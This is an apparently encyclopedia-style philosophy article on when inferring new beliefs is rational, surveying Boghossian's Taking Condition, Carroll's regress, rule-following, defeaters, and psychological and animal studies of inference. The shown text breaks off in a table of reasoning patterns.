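# When a step of inference is rational: reasoning from beliefs to new beliefs

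## What a step of inference is and what can be judged about it

Inference, or reasoning, is forming a new state of mind on the basis of existing ones. For example, someone may form a new belief, or give up an old one, because of other things they believe. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief, asks when such a step is rational. Philosophers have written about the standards for reasoning since at least Aristotle, but McHugh (2024), in *Norms of Reasoning*, finds little consensus on what the standards are or where they come from.

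The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, works with a deliberately simple case. A person wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. The person also knows something about rain and streets, and puts the two together:

1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained, the streets are wet.
3. So the streets are wet.

The new belief then affects which shoes the person puts on. Propositions 1 and 2 are the premises, 3 is the conclusion, and the pattern (p; if p then q; so q) is called modus ponens.

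Boghossian chose the rain step because it falls between the two kinds of thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when someone sees that one object is farther away than another. System 2 is slow and effortful, as when someone checks a complicated argument. The rain step is quick and takes little attention, but the person carries it out consciously and voluntarily. Boghossian calls this "System 1.5" and uses the word "inference" only for reasoning at that level and above. He also leaves out practical reasoning, which ends in an intention to do something, while McHugh includes it.

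### Inference and entailment

Entailment is a relation between propositions, the things that people believe and that are true or false. A set of propositions entails another proposition if that proposition cannot be false while all those in the set are true. Propositions 1 and 2 entail proposition 3 whether or not anyone thinks about them, but inferring 3 from 1 and 2 requires a thinker and takes time. Entailment and inference can each occur without the other. Someone who sees dripping umbrellas and concludes that it is raining has made an inference, although dripping umbrellas do not entail rain. And every belief entails infinitely many propositions that nobody ever infers.

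A rational thinker should not always believe what her beliefs obviously entail, as a case from Sturgeon (2022), in *Rationality and Higher-order Awareness*, shows. You believe that there are apples or oranges in the fridge, and you believe that there are no apples. These beliefs entail that there are oranges. Should you believe that there are oranges?

Suppose you believe that there are apples or oranges, and then you look and find no apples. Whether you should conclude that there are oranges depends on how you came by the first belief. If your partner put the shopping away and told you there were apples or oranges, you should conclude that there are oranges. But suppose you inferred that there were apples or oranges only from your belief that there were apples. You have now given up that belief, so you should also drop the belief that there are apples or oranges, and conclude nothing about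 oranges. The propositions and what they entail are the same in both cases, but the rational step differs because the beliefs have different histories.

Sturgeon adds that ordinary people can avoid the mistake because they keep a rough first-person record of which of their beliefs rest on which. He imagines Una, who is like us except that she lacks the concept of belief and so cannot keep such a record. When Una finds no apples, nothing in her view of the world connects the apples with her belief that there are apples or oranges, and Sturgeon holds that she may rationally infer that there are oranges. He also says that the distinction between trivial entailment and rational inference does not apply to a thinker like Una.

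The verdict on the fridge is plausible, but the general claim looks too strong. Suppose Una believes that it rained and that if it rained the streets are wet, and then she sees dry pavement. This gives her a reason not to conclude that the streets are wet, and she can have this reason without thinking about her own mind.

### The states a step starts from and ends in

A person may believe a proposition, disbelieve it, or suspend judgement about it. In *The Tale of Bella and Creda*, Sturgeon traces the everyday sorting of people into theists, atheists and agnostics to this scheme. These three attitudes are coarse-grained, meaning they do not come in degrees.

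Sturgeon (2020), in *The Rational Mind*, treats belief, disbelief and suspended judgement as three states in their own right. He rejects defining disbelief as belief in the negation, and suspended judgement as the absence of both belief and disbelief. The second definition fails because suspending judgement on a question requires having considered it. Someone who has never wondered whether it rained in Lima last night neither believes nor disbelieves that it did, but has not suspended judgement about it either.

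People also have degrees of confidence, which are fine-grained. One voter may be sure that a candidate will win, while another is three-quarters sure. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence when they give it as an exact number between 0 and 1, so the second voter has a credence of 0.75. Real confidence is often vaguer, and the number is then an idealisation.

The choice of states affects which standards apply. Drucker, in *Changes in Attitude*, remarks that most of the requirements epistemologists propose relate beliefs only to beliefs, or credences only to credences. A rule for someone who simply believes that it rained may therefore not apply to someone who is 0.8 confident that it did. How belief and credence are connected, and whether either reduces to the other, is a separate dispute.

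"Grain" can refer to whether an attitude comes in degrees, as above, or to how finely one distinguishes the propositions that are its content. The standard example of the second use involves Hesperus and Phosphorus, Greek names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Lederman's *Fine-grained semantics for attitude reports* (2021) starts from the observation that "Plato did not believe that Hesperus was Phosphorus" has an intuitively true reading. Plato surely believed that Hesperus was Hesperus. So if the sentence about Plato is true, "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" express different propositions, though both names refer to one planet. Lederman explains this with a theory on which two names for the same thing can differ in meaning.

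How finely we distinguish attitudes is independent of how finely we distinguish their contents. Plato's belief is coarse-grained as an attitude, since he either has it or lacks it, but its content is fine-grained. The usual probability models have attitudes as fine-grained as the real numbers, but they assign the same credence to any two logically equivalent propositions. The grain of content matters a good deal for inference because, on a coarse enough view of propositions, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express the same proposition, so someone who moves from one to the other has not formed a new belief.

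### Three places to find fault

McHugh's example is Ken, who believes that policies that hurt motorists are bad. He concludes from this that a new carbon tax is bad, and so forms an intention to campaign against it. Several things can go wrong in this process, and McHugh sorts them by where they occur.

Norms of starting points govern what Ken reasons from. He relies on the belief that the tax will hurt motorists, and if he has no good grounds for that belief, he is at fault before he has taken any step. His starting points are also faulty if he knows of benefits of the tax that make up for the harm and doesn't consider them.

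Norms of transitions govern the move from one belief to another. Suppose Ken goes straight from "policies that hurt motorists are bad" to "the carbon tax is bad" without relying on any belief that this tax hurts motorists. His inference is a non sequitur, even if there is nothing wrong with his general view about motorists.

Norms of end-states govern the attitudes Ken is left with. He ends up intending to campaign, and that intention may be unjustified. The fault usually comes from a bad starting point or a bad step, so we can't tell where Ken went wrong just from knowing that his intention is unjustified. It is harder to say whether an end-state can be bad when every starting point and every step was good. Worsnip argues in *Isolating Correct Reasoning* that it can, because small risks add up over a long chain of deductions.

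Worsnip also separates two questions about an end-state that are easy to confuse. One is whether each attitude is justified, meaning there are good reasons for it, and the other is whether the attitudes cohere. Someone who believes that it rained, that if it rained the streets are wet, and that the streets are not wet has incoherent beliefs. We can know this without knowing anything about the weather or the person's evidence, but the incoherence alone doesn't determine which of the three beliefs the person should give up. Philosophers call a demand for this kind of coherence a structural requirement.

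McHugh mentions that a reasoner can also be criticized for taking five steps where two equally good ones would do, for including irrelevant premises, or for thinking about the subject when they ought to be thinking about something else. These are real criticisms, but the argument can still be good.

### Having good grounds and believing on them

"Justified" can also mean either that someone has good evidence for a belief or that they hold the belief because of that evidence. Sturgeon illustrates the distinction with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson, who investigate a murder together and find evidence that the butler did it. Both believe that the butler is guilty, but Holmes believes it because of the evidence, while Watson believes it because he is prejudiced against Scots and the butler is Scottish.

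In one sense the two beliefs are equally justified, since each man has good grounds for what he believes. Epistemologists call this propositional justification, and it doesn't depend on whether the person uses those grounds. A person can even have it for something she doesn't believe, as when she has the evidence but hasn't yet drawn the conclusion. Only Holmes has doxastic justification, which requires basing the belief on those grounds. (Sturgeon draws the same distinction but says "rationality" instead of "justification".)

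Watson is an extreme case because he ignores the evidence entirely. A third investigator starts from the evidence but reasons fallaciously that the murderer wore gloves, butlers wear gloves, so the murderer was the butler. Suppose the gloves were among the clues, and the clues taken together really do point to the butler. This investigator has good grounds and bases the belief on some of them, yet the belief still seems badly held. If that is right, doxastic justification requires a good transition from evidence to belief, not just a connection between them. McHugh also links his norms at this point, holding that whether an end-state is doxastically justified depends on the starting points and transitions that produced it. In the propositional sense, Watson's belief is justified however he came by it.

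A person can have good grounds for a belief by luck. Sturgeon's example is Inspector Clouseau, the bungling film detective, who always finishes a case with a great deal of evidence for whatever he happens to believe, but never because he investigated well. His beliefs fit his evidence, but he deserves no credit for that. Sturgeon calls rationality agential when it is due to the believer's efforts as a thinker, and non-agential when it is not.

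### Four questions about theories of changing one's mind

Whether the agent does the work is the first of four questions by which Sturgeon sorts theories of rational change of mind. The chapter *Inference and Rationality* sets them out:

- **Agent or happening.** Do thinkers bring about the changes that the theory covers, or do the changes simply happen to them?
- **Dynamics or kinematics.** Does the theory deal with what drives a change of mind, or only with how the states before and after it are related?
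- **Everyday or ideal.** Does it use the rationality we expect of ordinary people, or that of a perfect reasoner?
- **Coarse or fine.** Are the states beliefs, disbeliefs and suspended judgements, or degrees of confidence?

The terms in the second question come from physics, where kinematics describes motion and dynamics explains it by forces. On the third question, Field (2021), reviewing Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, points out that the ideal requires credences that add up to exactly 1 and certainty in every logical truth, which is beyond most of us.

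The four questions have two possible answers each, which gives 16 kinds of theory. A theory of the rain step as Boghossian describes it would be about something an agent does, would have to mention what moves the person to the conclusion, and would apply to ordinary people and to beliefs rather than degrees of confidence. If only the last answer changed, it would be a theory of how somebody fairly confident of rain reasons to a degree of confidence in wet streets. If all four changed, it would be a theory of what a perfect reasoner's credences should be before and after receiving evidence they did not seek.

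The first question concerns which changes a theory covers, and the second concerns what it tries to explain about them. A theory could therefore cover only deliberate changes of mind and still do no more than compare the states before and after, without explaining what drives the change. So those of the sixteen that combine these two answers need not be empty.

Sturgeon holds that rational inference belongs with the non-ideal rationality of agential dynamics. This answers three of the four questions and leaves two of the sixteen kinds, one for coarse states and one for fine. The view draws on the idea of a reason that both produces the new attitude and is evidence for it, with the two roles fused. Watson has no such reason, because his belief comes from a prejudice and not from his evidence.

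### The order of the questions

The first question about a step is whether it is an inference at all, because if one thought merely sets off another, there are no premises to criticise. If it is an inference, the second question is what makes the transition good, regardless of whether the premises are. The third is what entitles anyone to use basic rules such as modus ponens. Even when the transition is good, the reasoner can give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion, so the fourth question is which to do. The last is how much risk an accepted conclusion inherits from its premises.

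Because risk comes in degrees, there are also questions about how inferring differs from adjusting one's confidence to new evidence, and how confidence relates to plain belief. A separate question about knowledge is whether someone who knows the premises and competently deduces the conclusion thereby knows the conclusion. The remaining two questions are about the limits of real reasoners. One is what to expect of a person who has not worked out the consequences of her beliefs, and the other is how working them out can teach her anything if her premises already entailed them.

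## Telling an inference from one thought merely causing another

Inferring a conclusion takes more than having a belief in the premises cause a belief in the conclusion. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives an example, which Boghossian retells. A man sees Aline and so believes that he sees her. This belief makes him drop his coffee, the coffee stains his shirt, and he then believes that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer the stain from Aline's presence.

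In the coffee case the cause works by a roundabout route, through a hand and a cup, which philosophers call a deviant causal chain. Requiring a direct route would not fix the proposal. Imagine a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", is immediately caused by that thought to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first.

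According to Boghossian, who follows a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege, the man isn't inferring because he doesn't regard his fun as a reason to think that there is suffering. Boghossian therefore proposes the Taking Condition, on which a thinker infers only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this. So the person who works out that the streets are wet must take last night's rain, together with what she knows about rain and streets, to support that conclusion.

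Boghossian admits that the condition doesn't rule out deviant causes, since the taking would also have to produce the conclusion in the right way. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, suspect that this makes the condition unnecessary, because the right kind of causal connection, whatever it is, will probably exclude the depressed man even without the taking.

They also point out that taking premises to support a conclusion requires representing them as supporting it, and that this representation must help to explain why the thinker draws the conclusion. Taking is therefore more than treating one thing as supporting another. A person can do that without having any thought about support, just by behaving in a way that would make sense only if the one supported the other. If taking were only treating, few philosophers would deny the condition, and it would not be very informative.

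### The case for the condition

Boghossian's main argument is that inference is something people do, with the aim of working out what their beliefs support, whereas the depressed man's gloomy thought just happens to him. McHugh and Way agree that inference has an aim, but they think the aim is to find out the truth about something, such as whether the streets are wet. The Taking Condition may still seem to follow, because if pursuing an aim requires believing that what you are doing will serve it, you would infer from the rain that the streets are wet only if you believed that the rain supports that conclusion.

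But then every inference would rest on an earlier piece of practical reasoning: I want to know whether the streets are wet, inferring from the rain is a way to find out, so I will infer. Practical reasoning has an aim too, so it would need another piece of practical reasoning before it, and so on without end. So it must be possible to reason with an aim without first thinking about whether the reasoning serves it. I think McHugh and Way are right about this, and that the fact that inference is active doesn't establish the condition.

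Boghossian also uses the condition to distinguish deductive from inductive inference. If someone tells a scientist that her premises make her conclusion likely but don't entail it, she needn't mind. A mathematician should mind. The premises and conclusion alone give us only two standards to apply to an inference, so the difference between the two people seems to lie in how each takes the premises to bear on the conclusion. McHugh and Way grant this for people who have such an intention, but reply that a person can reason without any view on the matter. Someone who sees dripping umbrellas and concludes that it is raining may never have considered whether the umbrellas guarantee rain or only make it likely. (Boghossian has a further argument from inferences that seem impossible to make, such as a leap from the axioms of arithmetic straight to Fermat's Last Theorem.)

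The oddness of saying "p, so q, but p does not support q" is better evidence. McHugh and Way imagine someone who concludes from a promising horoscope that he will pass a test, while judging that the horoscope doesn't support this conclusion. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, calls the oddness of such cases the Inferential Moorean Phenomenon, after G. E. Moore, who noted that it is absurd to say "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The man with the horoscope seems to contradict himself. This is puzzling because an inference is a transition, not a statement, and it is hard to see how a transition could contradict anything. The puzzle goes away if inferring includes taking the premises to support the conclusion, since the man then both accepts and denies that the horoscope is evidence that he will pass.

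McHugh and Way reply that it is just as odd to say "it is raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is". We can't explain this by supposing that believing something includes believing you have a reason for it, because that second belief would require a third, and so on. So a state of mind can be plainly irrational without containing two contradictory beliefs, and inferring against your own view of the evidence may be irrational in this way.

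They are willing to accept a weaker claim, which they call the Commitment Condition. On the version they favour, a person who infers q from p would be irrational to deny that p supports q, or to suspend judgement about it, but need not have thought about whether it does. This fits the horoscope case as well as the Taking Condition does. It doesn't explain how a transition between beliefs can create such a commitment, which Hlobil would still want to know.

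### Taking as a belief, and Carroll's regress

Whether the stronger condition is worth adopting depends on what it could be to take one's premises to support one's conclusion. Critics object that such taking requires too much of children and animals, would itself need justifying, and has no clear role.

The obvious proposal is that someone who infers that the streets are wet must believe "my judging these premises supports my judging the conclusion", but this gets her reason wrong. She concludes that the streets are wet because it rained, not because she judges that it rained. The proposal also seems to demand too much sophistication. Boghossian imagines a child, Luke, playing hide-and-seek with Drew. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree and thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so he must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning,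 but he may have no concept of one judgement supporting another. The philosopher Philip Pettit instead requires reasoners to have thoughts about propositions, such as that one follows from others. This doesn't require beliefs about one's own mind, but it still seems a lot to ask of Luke.

A plain conditional is easier for a child: if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet. The difficulty now is to say what this belief does. Lewis Carroll exposed the problem in 1895 in a short dialogue, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", in which the Tortoise grants the premises of a simple argument and invites Achilles to make him accept the conclusion. Carroll used an argument about a triangle, but the rain example works as well:

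1. The Tortoise accepts that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet. He does not yet accept that the streets are wet.
2. Achilles asks him to accept also that if those two things are true, then the streets are wet. The Tortoise agrees, and this becomes a third premise.
3. The Tortoise now has three premises and still has to get from them to the conclusion. So Achilles asks him to accept that if all three are true, then the streets are wet. This becomes a fourth premise.
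4. The same question comes up about the four premises, and then about the five. The list gets longer for ever, and the Tortoise never concludes that the streets are wet.

Adding premises is not the same as drawing a conclusion from them. So if inferring requires a belief that the premises support the conclusion, that belief can't be just another premise. Boghossian objects that treating it as a background belief instead would be circular, because a premise differs from a background belief in that the conclusion is based on the premise, and basing a conclusion on a premise is what we were trying to explain.

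Another question is what makes the belief about support rational. McHugh and Way consider a detective who believes that the fingerprints on the weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. People don't perceive relations of support, so the detective would normally infer this belief from the fact that the prints are the butler's and a general principle about prints on weapons. That inference would need its own rational belief about support, and so on. To end the regress, some belief about support must be rational without inference, and it isn't clear how one could be.

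### Taking as an intuition

An intuition here is an intellectual seeming. It seems to many people that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, and it still seems so after they learn that there aren't. Seemings, like perceptual experiences, arguably need no justification, so if it just seems to the detective that the prints support the butler's guilt, we don't have to ask what makes that seeming rational.

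This answers the complaint about justification, but Luke would still need the concept of support to have an intuition about it. We also still don't know how the intuition leads anyone to the conclusion if it isn't an extra premise.

The feature that makes intuitions attractive also causes a problem. Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, illustrates it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. The lines can still look unequal to someone who knows the illusion and believes they are equal, and that person isn't irrational. But there is something irrational about making an inference that one believes to be bad. So a clash between an intuition and a belief can't explain the oddness of the horoscope case.

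A case in Valaris's *What Reasoning Might Be* supports the same view. Tom believes for superstitious reasons that certain spots on a face are the mark of a demon and a sign of approaching death. He sees such spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a symptom of advanced disease, so they do support his conclusion, and it seems to Tom that they do. But his conclusion is still unjustified. Valaris says this is because Tom isn't justified in taking the spots as evidence, which makes sense only if takings can be justified or unjustified. One could instead blame the superstitious theory Tom reasons from, so I put more weight on the Müller-Lyer case.

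### Taking as following a rule

Perhaps the thinker only needs to follow a rule, without having a separate state about each inference. Boghossian gives the example of a rule to answer every email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. Anyone who follows this rule treats the arrival of such an email as a reason to answer it, so a kind of taking seems to be built into following rules. Rule-following would also explain why someone who can infer that the streets are wet can make an inference of the same form about exotic space-times, even if she knows very little about them. She follows modus ponens in both cases.

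But what is it to follow a rule, and not just to behave as the rule requires? The natural answer is that the person has the rule in mind, sees that it applies, and concludes that she should do what it prescribes. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, spells out the regress to which this leads. For the rain case it runs like this:

1. To infer that the streets are wet, the person has to follow modus ponens.
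2. To follow modus ponens, she has to work out that it applies: premises of a certain form permit a certain conclusion, these premises have that form, so they permit this conclusion.
3. Working this out is itself an inference, so she has to follow a rule in order to do it.
4. To follow that rule she has to make yet another inference, and so on.

Each inference would need another inference before it, so she would have to finish infinitely many before she could make any. Carroll's regress is different, because his Tortoise keeps adding premises to a single argument.

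Boghossian considers two ways out. One is to say that following a rule is only a disposition to behave in accordance with it. But then inference again looks like one thought causing another, and we can no longer give the ordinary explanation that a person has the disposition because she follows the rule. The other is to say that unconscious processes carry out the inferences, but Wright points out that a brain can't finish an infinite series of inferences any more than a person can.

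Wright adds a dilemma for the view that a thinker must approve each inference through some inner state, conscious or not. If the state covers all steps of a certain form, she needs an inference to apply it to the present step. If it covers only the present step, then since people can make any number of new inferences, it seems that she must have derived it from something more general, which also takes an inference.

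In 2012 Boghossian concluded that we should accept following a rule as a primitive notion, one that can't be analysed further. McHugh and Way say that a primitive state of taking explains nothing unless more is said about it, and Hlobil makes a similar complaint about primitive rule-following. To explain why it is irrational to make an inference one believes to be bad, Boghossian has to assume that it is irrational to follow a rule in a way one believes to be incorrect, and that assumption needs explaining just as much.

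In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian became more optimistic. On his account, the thinker enters the taking state through an intuition, so she needs no earlier inference. The state can then guide her to the conclusion without a further inference, much as a tennis player's general intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left guides her strokes without her reasoning about each ball. In quick inferences like the rain case, the taking is tacit, like a person's knowledge of how to operate a phone when they no longer think about the steps.

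The tennis example does seem to show that a general state can guide behaviour without inference, and this stops the regress. But it also helps critics of the condition. Wright had already asked why, if a thinker can properly move from a general state to a particular response without taking the state to support the response, she couldn't make an ordinary inference in the same way. I don't see a good answer in Boghossian's later paper. He argues there that without a taking state we would have a mere association of thoughts, but the tennis player's stroke isn't a mere association, even though she has no thought that her intention supports it.

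### Inference without taking

Wright's own suggestion, the Simple Proposal, is that a thinker infers a conclusion when she accepts some premises, moves to accept the conclusion, and does so for the reason that she accepts the premises. He models this on ordinary action. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge heads for the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain her action and make it rational. She doesn't also have to think that they are good reasons to go, since a child or a smart dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

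Wright thinks that even a principle such as "do what you believe will satisfy your desires" can govern her action without her accepting it. If a creature regularly failed to act as its supposed beliefs and desires would lead it to, we would have no grounds for crediting it with them. So conforming to the principle, on the whole, is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. Wright suggests that basic rules of inference have the same role for beliefs, and that Luke can therefore reason well without accepting any rule.

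Wright points out a difficulty with this. Children and some adults regularly infer in unsound patterns, such as "if it rained, the streets are wet; it didn't rain; so they aren't wet". Having beliefs clearly doesn't require conforming to that pattern, so the analogy with action leaves it unclear what makes such a step an inference. The Simple Proposal answers this only if we know what it is to accept something for a particular reason, and Wright has no analysis of that. We can say that the depressed man's reason for believing in the suffering isn't that he is having fun, but that is close to restating that he didn't infer one from the other.

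McHugh and Way also drop the condition, and they use an aim of reasoning and dispositions to explain what distinguishes inference. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, agrees that the condition is unnecessary and adds that the condition can't plausibly account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

### Evidence that the premises no longer support the conclusion

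Valaris (2020), in *Reasoning, Defeasibility, and the Taking Condition*, argues that those who drop the taking condition can't explain a common way for an inference to go bad. Fred sees that the lights are on in Nadia's house and infers that she is at home. If he then turns round and sees Nadia, he has evidence against his conclusion, and it is clear why he should give that conclusion up. Epistemologists call such evidence a rebutting defeater. Suppose instead he learns that Nadia, who usually lives alone, has relatives staying with her. This doesn't make her any less likely to be at home, but it means that someone else may have turned on the lights, so Fred should be less confident. Evidence of this kind, which bears on the connection between premise and conclusion, is an undercutting defeater.

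Valaris thinks this matters to Fred's inference because inferring partly consists in taking the lights to support the conclusion, and Fred can no longer rationally do so. If Fred could infer without any opinion about whether the lights support the conclusion, it would be surprising that evidence on this question could make his inference irrational.

One reply is that, given the news about the relatives, the lights are no longer a reason to think Nadia is at home. Valaris answers that undercutting evidence can be misleading. For example, Zahra hears a fire alarm in her hotel and believes that elevators are unsafe in a fire. The elevator is in fact the safest way out, so there may well be good reason for her to take it, but it would still be irrational for her to conclude that she should.

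In a later paper, McHugh and Way also reply that reasoning aims at true beliefs, so anyone who reasons from premises she thinks don't support the conclusion is knowingly using an unreliable means. Valaris objects that using a means you believe to be unreliable is irrational only if you realise you are using it. A walker with a faulty compass might head south while trying to get north. He believes going south is a bad way to get north, but he isn't irrational, because he thinks he is going north. So the reply works only if the reasoner recognises her reasoning as her means to a true belief, and Valaris says this amounts to believing that her premises support her conclusion.

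I doubt the last step. Fred can know that he is going by the lights without having any opinion about how good a guide they are. When he learns about the relatives, he gets a reason to think that the lights are a poor guide, and it is irrational to keep relying on them as before. This requires only that Fred can recognise what he is relying on, which is less than the Taking Condition demands.

Valaris tries to avoid the regress by separating drawing a conclusion from assessing what supports what. On this view, taking the lights to support the conclusion is having a conditional belief, "Nadia is at home, given that the lights are on". Fred might form it by imagining the most plausible situations in which the lights are on and noticing that Nadia is at home in them. Once he has this belief and believes that the lights are on, he has no further step to take. This stops Carroll's regress only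 if forming the conditional belief isn't itself an inference, and some people would say that what Fred does in his imagination is an inference.

### Taking as part of the act of inferring

Hlobil agrees with Boghossian that inference requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion, but argues that this taking can't be a belief because nobody can get it from testimony. G. H. Hardy once remarked that his cab's number was 1729, and Srinivasa Ramanujan replied that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. Suppose, simplifying, that Ramanujan inferred this from the cab's number in one step. Hardy could believe, on Ramanujan's word, that the premise supports the conclusion. He could then use "if the number is 1729, it is the smallest such number" as a second premise, but he still couldn't go directly from the number to the conclusion, as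 Ramanujan did. If the taking were a belief, Hardy could have acquired it from Ramanujan's testimony and made the same direct inference.

Hlobil compares inferring to judging. To judge that it is raining is to take it to be true that it is raining, and this takes only one judgement. In the same way, Hlobil says, to infer is to attach "inferential force" to a whole argument, premises and conclusion together, and to do this is to take the premises to support the conclusion. Because this taking is the inference itself, it doesn't have to be justified beforehand, so no regress starts. Luke doesn't need the concept of support either. It is enough that he would feel a conflict if he came to believe that the bicycle had nothing to do with where Drew is.

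Hlobil's account deals with the critics' complaints better than the other accounts of taking do. But it makes taking the premises to support a conclusion the same thing as drawing that conclusion, so taking no longer explains why anyone draws it, and Hlobil defends only the first half of Boghossian's condition. I also wonder how much the term "inferential force" explains. Someone who attaches this force can't rationally deny that the premises support the conclusion, or go on believing the premises without believing the conclusion, but these are much the same facts that we wanted to understand. Hlobil's comparison with judgement, which commits a thinker in a similar way, does make the commitment less mysterious.

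One similar idea is that taking is an aspect of believing, so that believing something because of an inference is partly taking one's reasons to support it. Blake-Turner, in *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, aims to keep the thinker's representation of support while avoiding Carroll's regress. Peacocke (2026), in *Deductive Inference and Mental Agency*, accepts that a thinker who deduces must take the premises to support the conclusion, and explains deduction by two new relations, one between contents and the other in the psychology of mental action.

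Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, reports Eric Marcus's general objection to accounts that replace the belief that the premises support the conclusion with some other attitude. If an inference needs an attitude to justify it, that attitude will also need something to justify it, whether or not it is a belief. The objection is strong against intuitions and special attitudes that come before the inference, but weaker against Hlobil, for whom taking the premises to support the conclusion is the same act as making the inference.

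### Inference as a psychological process

Philosophers who study inference as a natural process tend to start with what distinguishes it from association, and they don't require it to be conscious. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a bare inferential transition as one between thoughts with a sentence-like structure, produced by that structure and a logical rule built into the mind. They hold that a bare transition is enough for implicit taking, and that a rich one, which the person is also disposed to endorse, gives explicit taking.

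Inferences and associations also change in different ways. If you learn that bananas are really red, you will stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. An association between thoughts of two things weakens only if you repeatedly encounter one thing without the other, and learning that the things are unrelated doesn't remove it.

The experiment that bears most directly on unconscious inference is by Reverberi and colleagues (2012). Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. Then p appeared for 50 milliseconds between masking patterns, too briefly for them to see it consciously. This made q easier for them to process, but flashing q instead didn't make p easier to process. If the effect came only from associating the two parts of the sentence, we would expect it in both directions, so it looks as if the participants' minds applied modus ponens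 without their noticing. But processing q more easily doesn't show that they came to believe it.

In an experiment by Handley and colleagues (2011), participants read modus ponens arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. They were faster and more accurate when judging whether it followed. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, for instance that a feather is heavy, judgements of believability became slower and less accurate, but judgements about logic hardly changed. So people seem to register what follows even when their task is something else.

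Logical rules don't seem to cover all human inference. In an example from Valaris, Jacinta hears the doorbell and infers that Amit is home, because she knows that he went out without his keys and should be back about now. She isn't following a rule to believe that Amit is home whenever the doorbell rings. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that she has unstated premises from which the conclusion follows logically. But almost any inference of this kind can fail when the reasoner learns something new. "Tweety is a bird" is a good reason to think that Tweety can fly until you learn that Tweety is an emu. Tweety is still a bird, so a rule based only on the form of the premises would still allow the conclusion. Rules with exceptions would help, but Valaris thinks that they would only record what Jacinta believes about Amit, the keys and the door, and that she might use such a rule only once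 in her life.

Boghossian's objection is different. He argues that epistemologists care about inference because it makes some of a person's beliefs their reasons for others, and because we hold people responsible for how well they reason. We don't hold people responsible for what their visual system computes. The disagreement is partly about which process to call inference, and both sides could be right about the process they have in mind. The masked-premise experiment is weak evidence about whether people who infer consciously must have a view about how well their premises support their conclusion.

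Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, looks for something between a mere process and a belief about it. Psychologists have found that feelings, such as being right or unsure, help people monitor many kinds of thinking and affect how the thinking continues. Shea suggests that inferences probably come with a feeling of reliability or unreliability, and that this feeling is the thinker's appreciation that the conclusion follows. The feeling can lead the thinker to go on or to check again, and it doesn't seem to require the concept of support. But a person can have the feeling and judge it misleading without being irrational, as with the Müller-Lyer lines, so it can't by itself account for the horoscope case. The feeling seems more likely to help people keep track of their inferences than to be what makes them inferences.

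### Animals

Animals are the hardest test for the view that inference requires thoughts about support. Melis describes an experiment that the psychologist Josep Call ran with great apes in 2004. Each ape saw two empty cups, which were then hidden by a screen. It saw the experimenter put food behind the screen, but not which cup the food went into. The experimenter then removed the screen, showed that one cup was empty, and let the ape choose. Many apes immediately chose the other cup without looking inside either.

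The ape's step looks a lot like reasoning from "the food is in this one or that one" and "it is not in this one" to "it is in that one". Call and others ran many control conditions to rule out learned associations. Psychologists who study animals also treat success on the first trial as a sign of inference, since animals learn associations gradually. The apes might just be updating a mental picture of where the food is, without using anything like "or" and "not". Melis thinks the comparison with human inference holds either way, because the ape accepts something new on the basis of what it has seen and corrects its picture of the world when the evidence changes. It can do this without thinking that its earlier picture was wrong.

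Melis concludes that we need an unreflective notion of taking that applies to apes and small children as well as adults. Boghossian thinks children infer, since they understand "so" early and we tell them not to jump to conclusions, but he excludes animals because he doubts that they have the control that would make them responsible for their conclusions. That may be a good reason not to blame an ape for a bad choice of cup, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the ape chose the second cup because the first was empty. If the ape did choose it for that reason, Wright's Simple Proposal would apply to the ape as readily as to Luke.

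## Judging the step apart from its premises

A step of reasoning can be good even if it starts from something false or foolish. McHugh and Way (2016), in *What is Good Reasoning?*, borrow an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. You intend to drink some gin and believe that your glass contains gin, so you form the intention to take a sip. The glass actually contains petrol. Taking a sip would be very unwise, but the step from your original intention and belief to your new intention was good.

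McHugh compares two people who have the same wicked plan and the same stupid beliefs about how to carry it out. One then intends to take the means he believes are necessary, while the other intends not to take them. Their plans and beliefs are equally bad, but the second has made an extra mistake.

Whether a step is good also depends on which attitudes it connects. The philosopher John Broome uses the example of visiting Venice, where people selling handbags will pester you. If you believe that you will go, you can correctly infer that they will pester you. But if you intend to go, you can't correctly reason from that to an intention that they pester you. The propositions are the same in both cases, so a valid argument connecting them is not enough to make a step good.

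### Good patterns and their defeaters

Philosophers usually assume that a particular step is good because it fits a good general pattern. McHugh offers four plausible examples, to which the last column adds what would spoil the step:

| Pattern | You start from | You end with | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Believing p, and believing that if p then q | Believing q | None |
| Means and ends | Intending to do E, and believing that E requires doing M | Intending to do M | None |
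| Testimony | Believing that someone told you that p | Believing p | The speaker is a liar |
| Promising | Believing that you promised to do A | Intending to do A | Someone forced you to promise |

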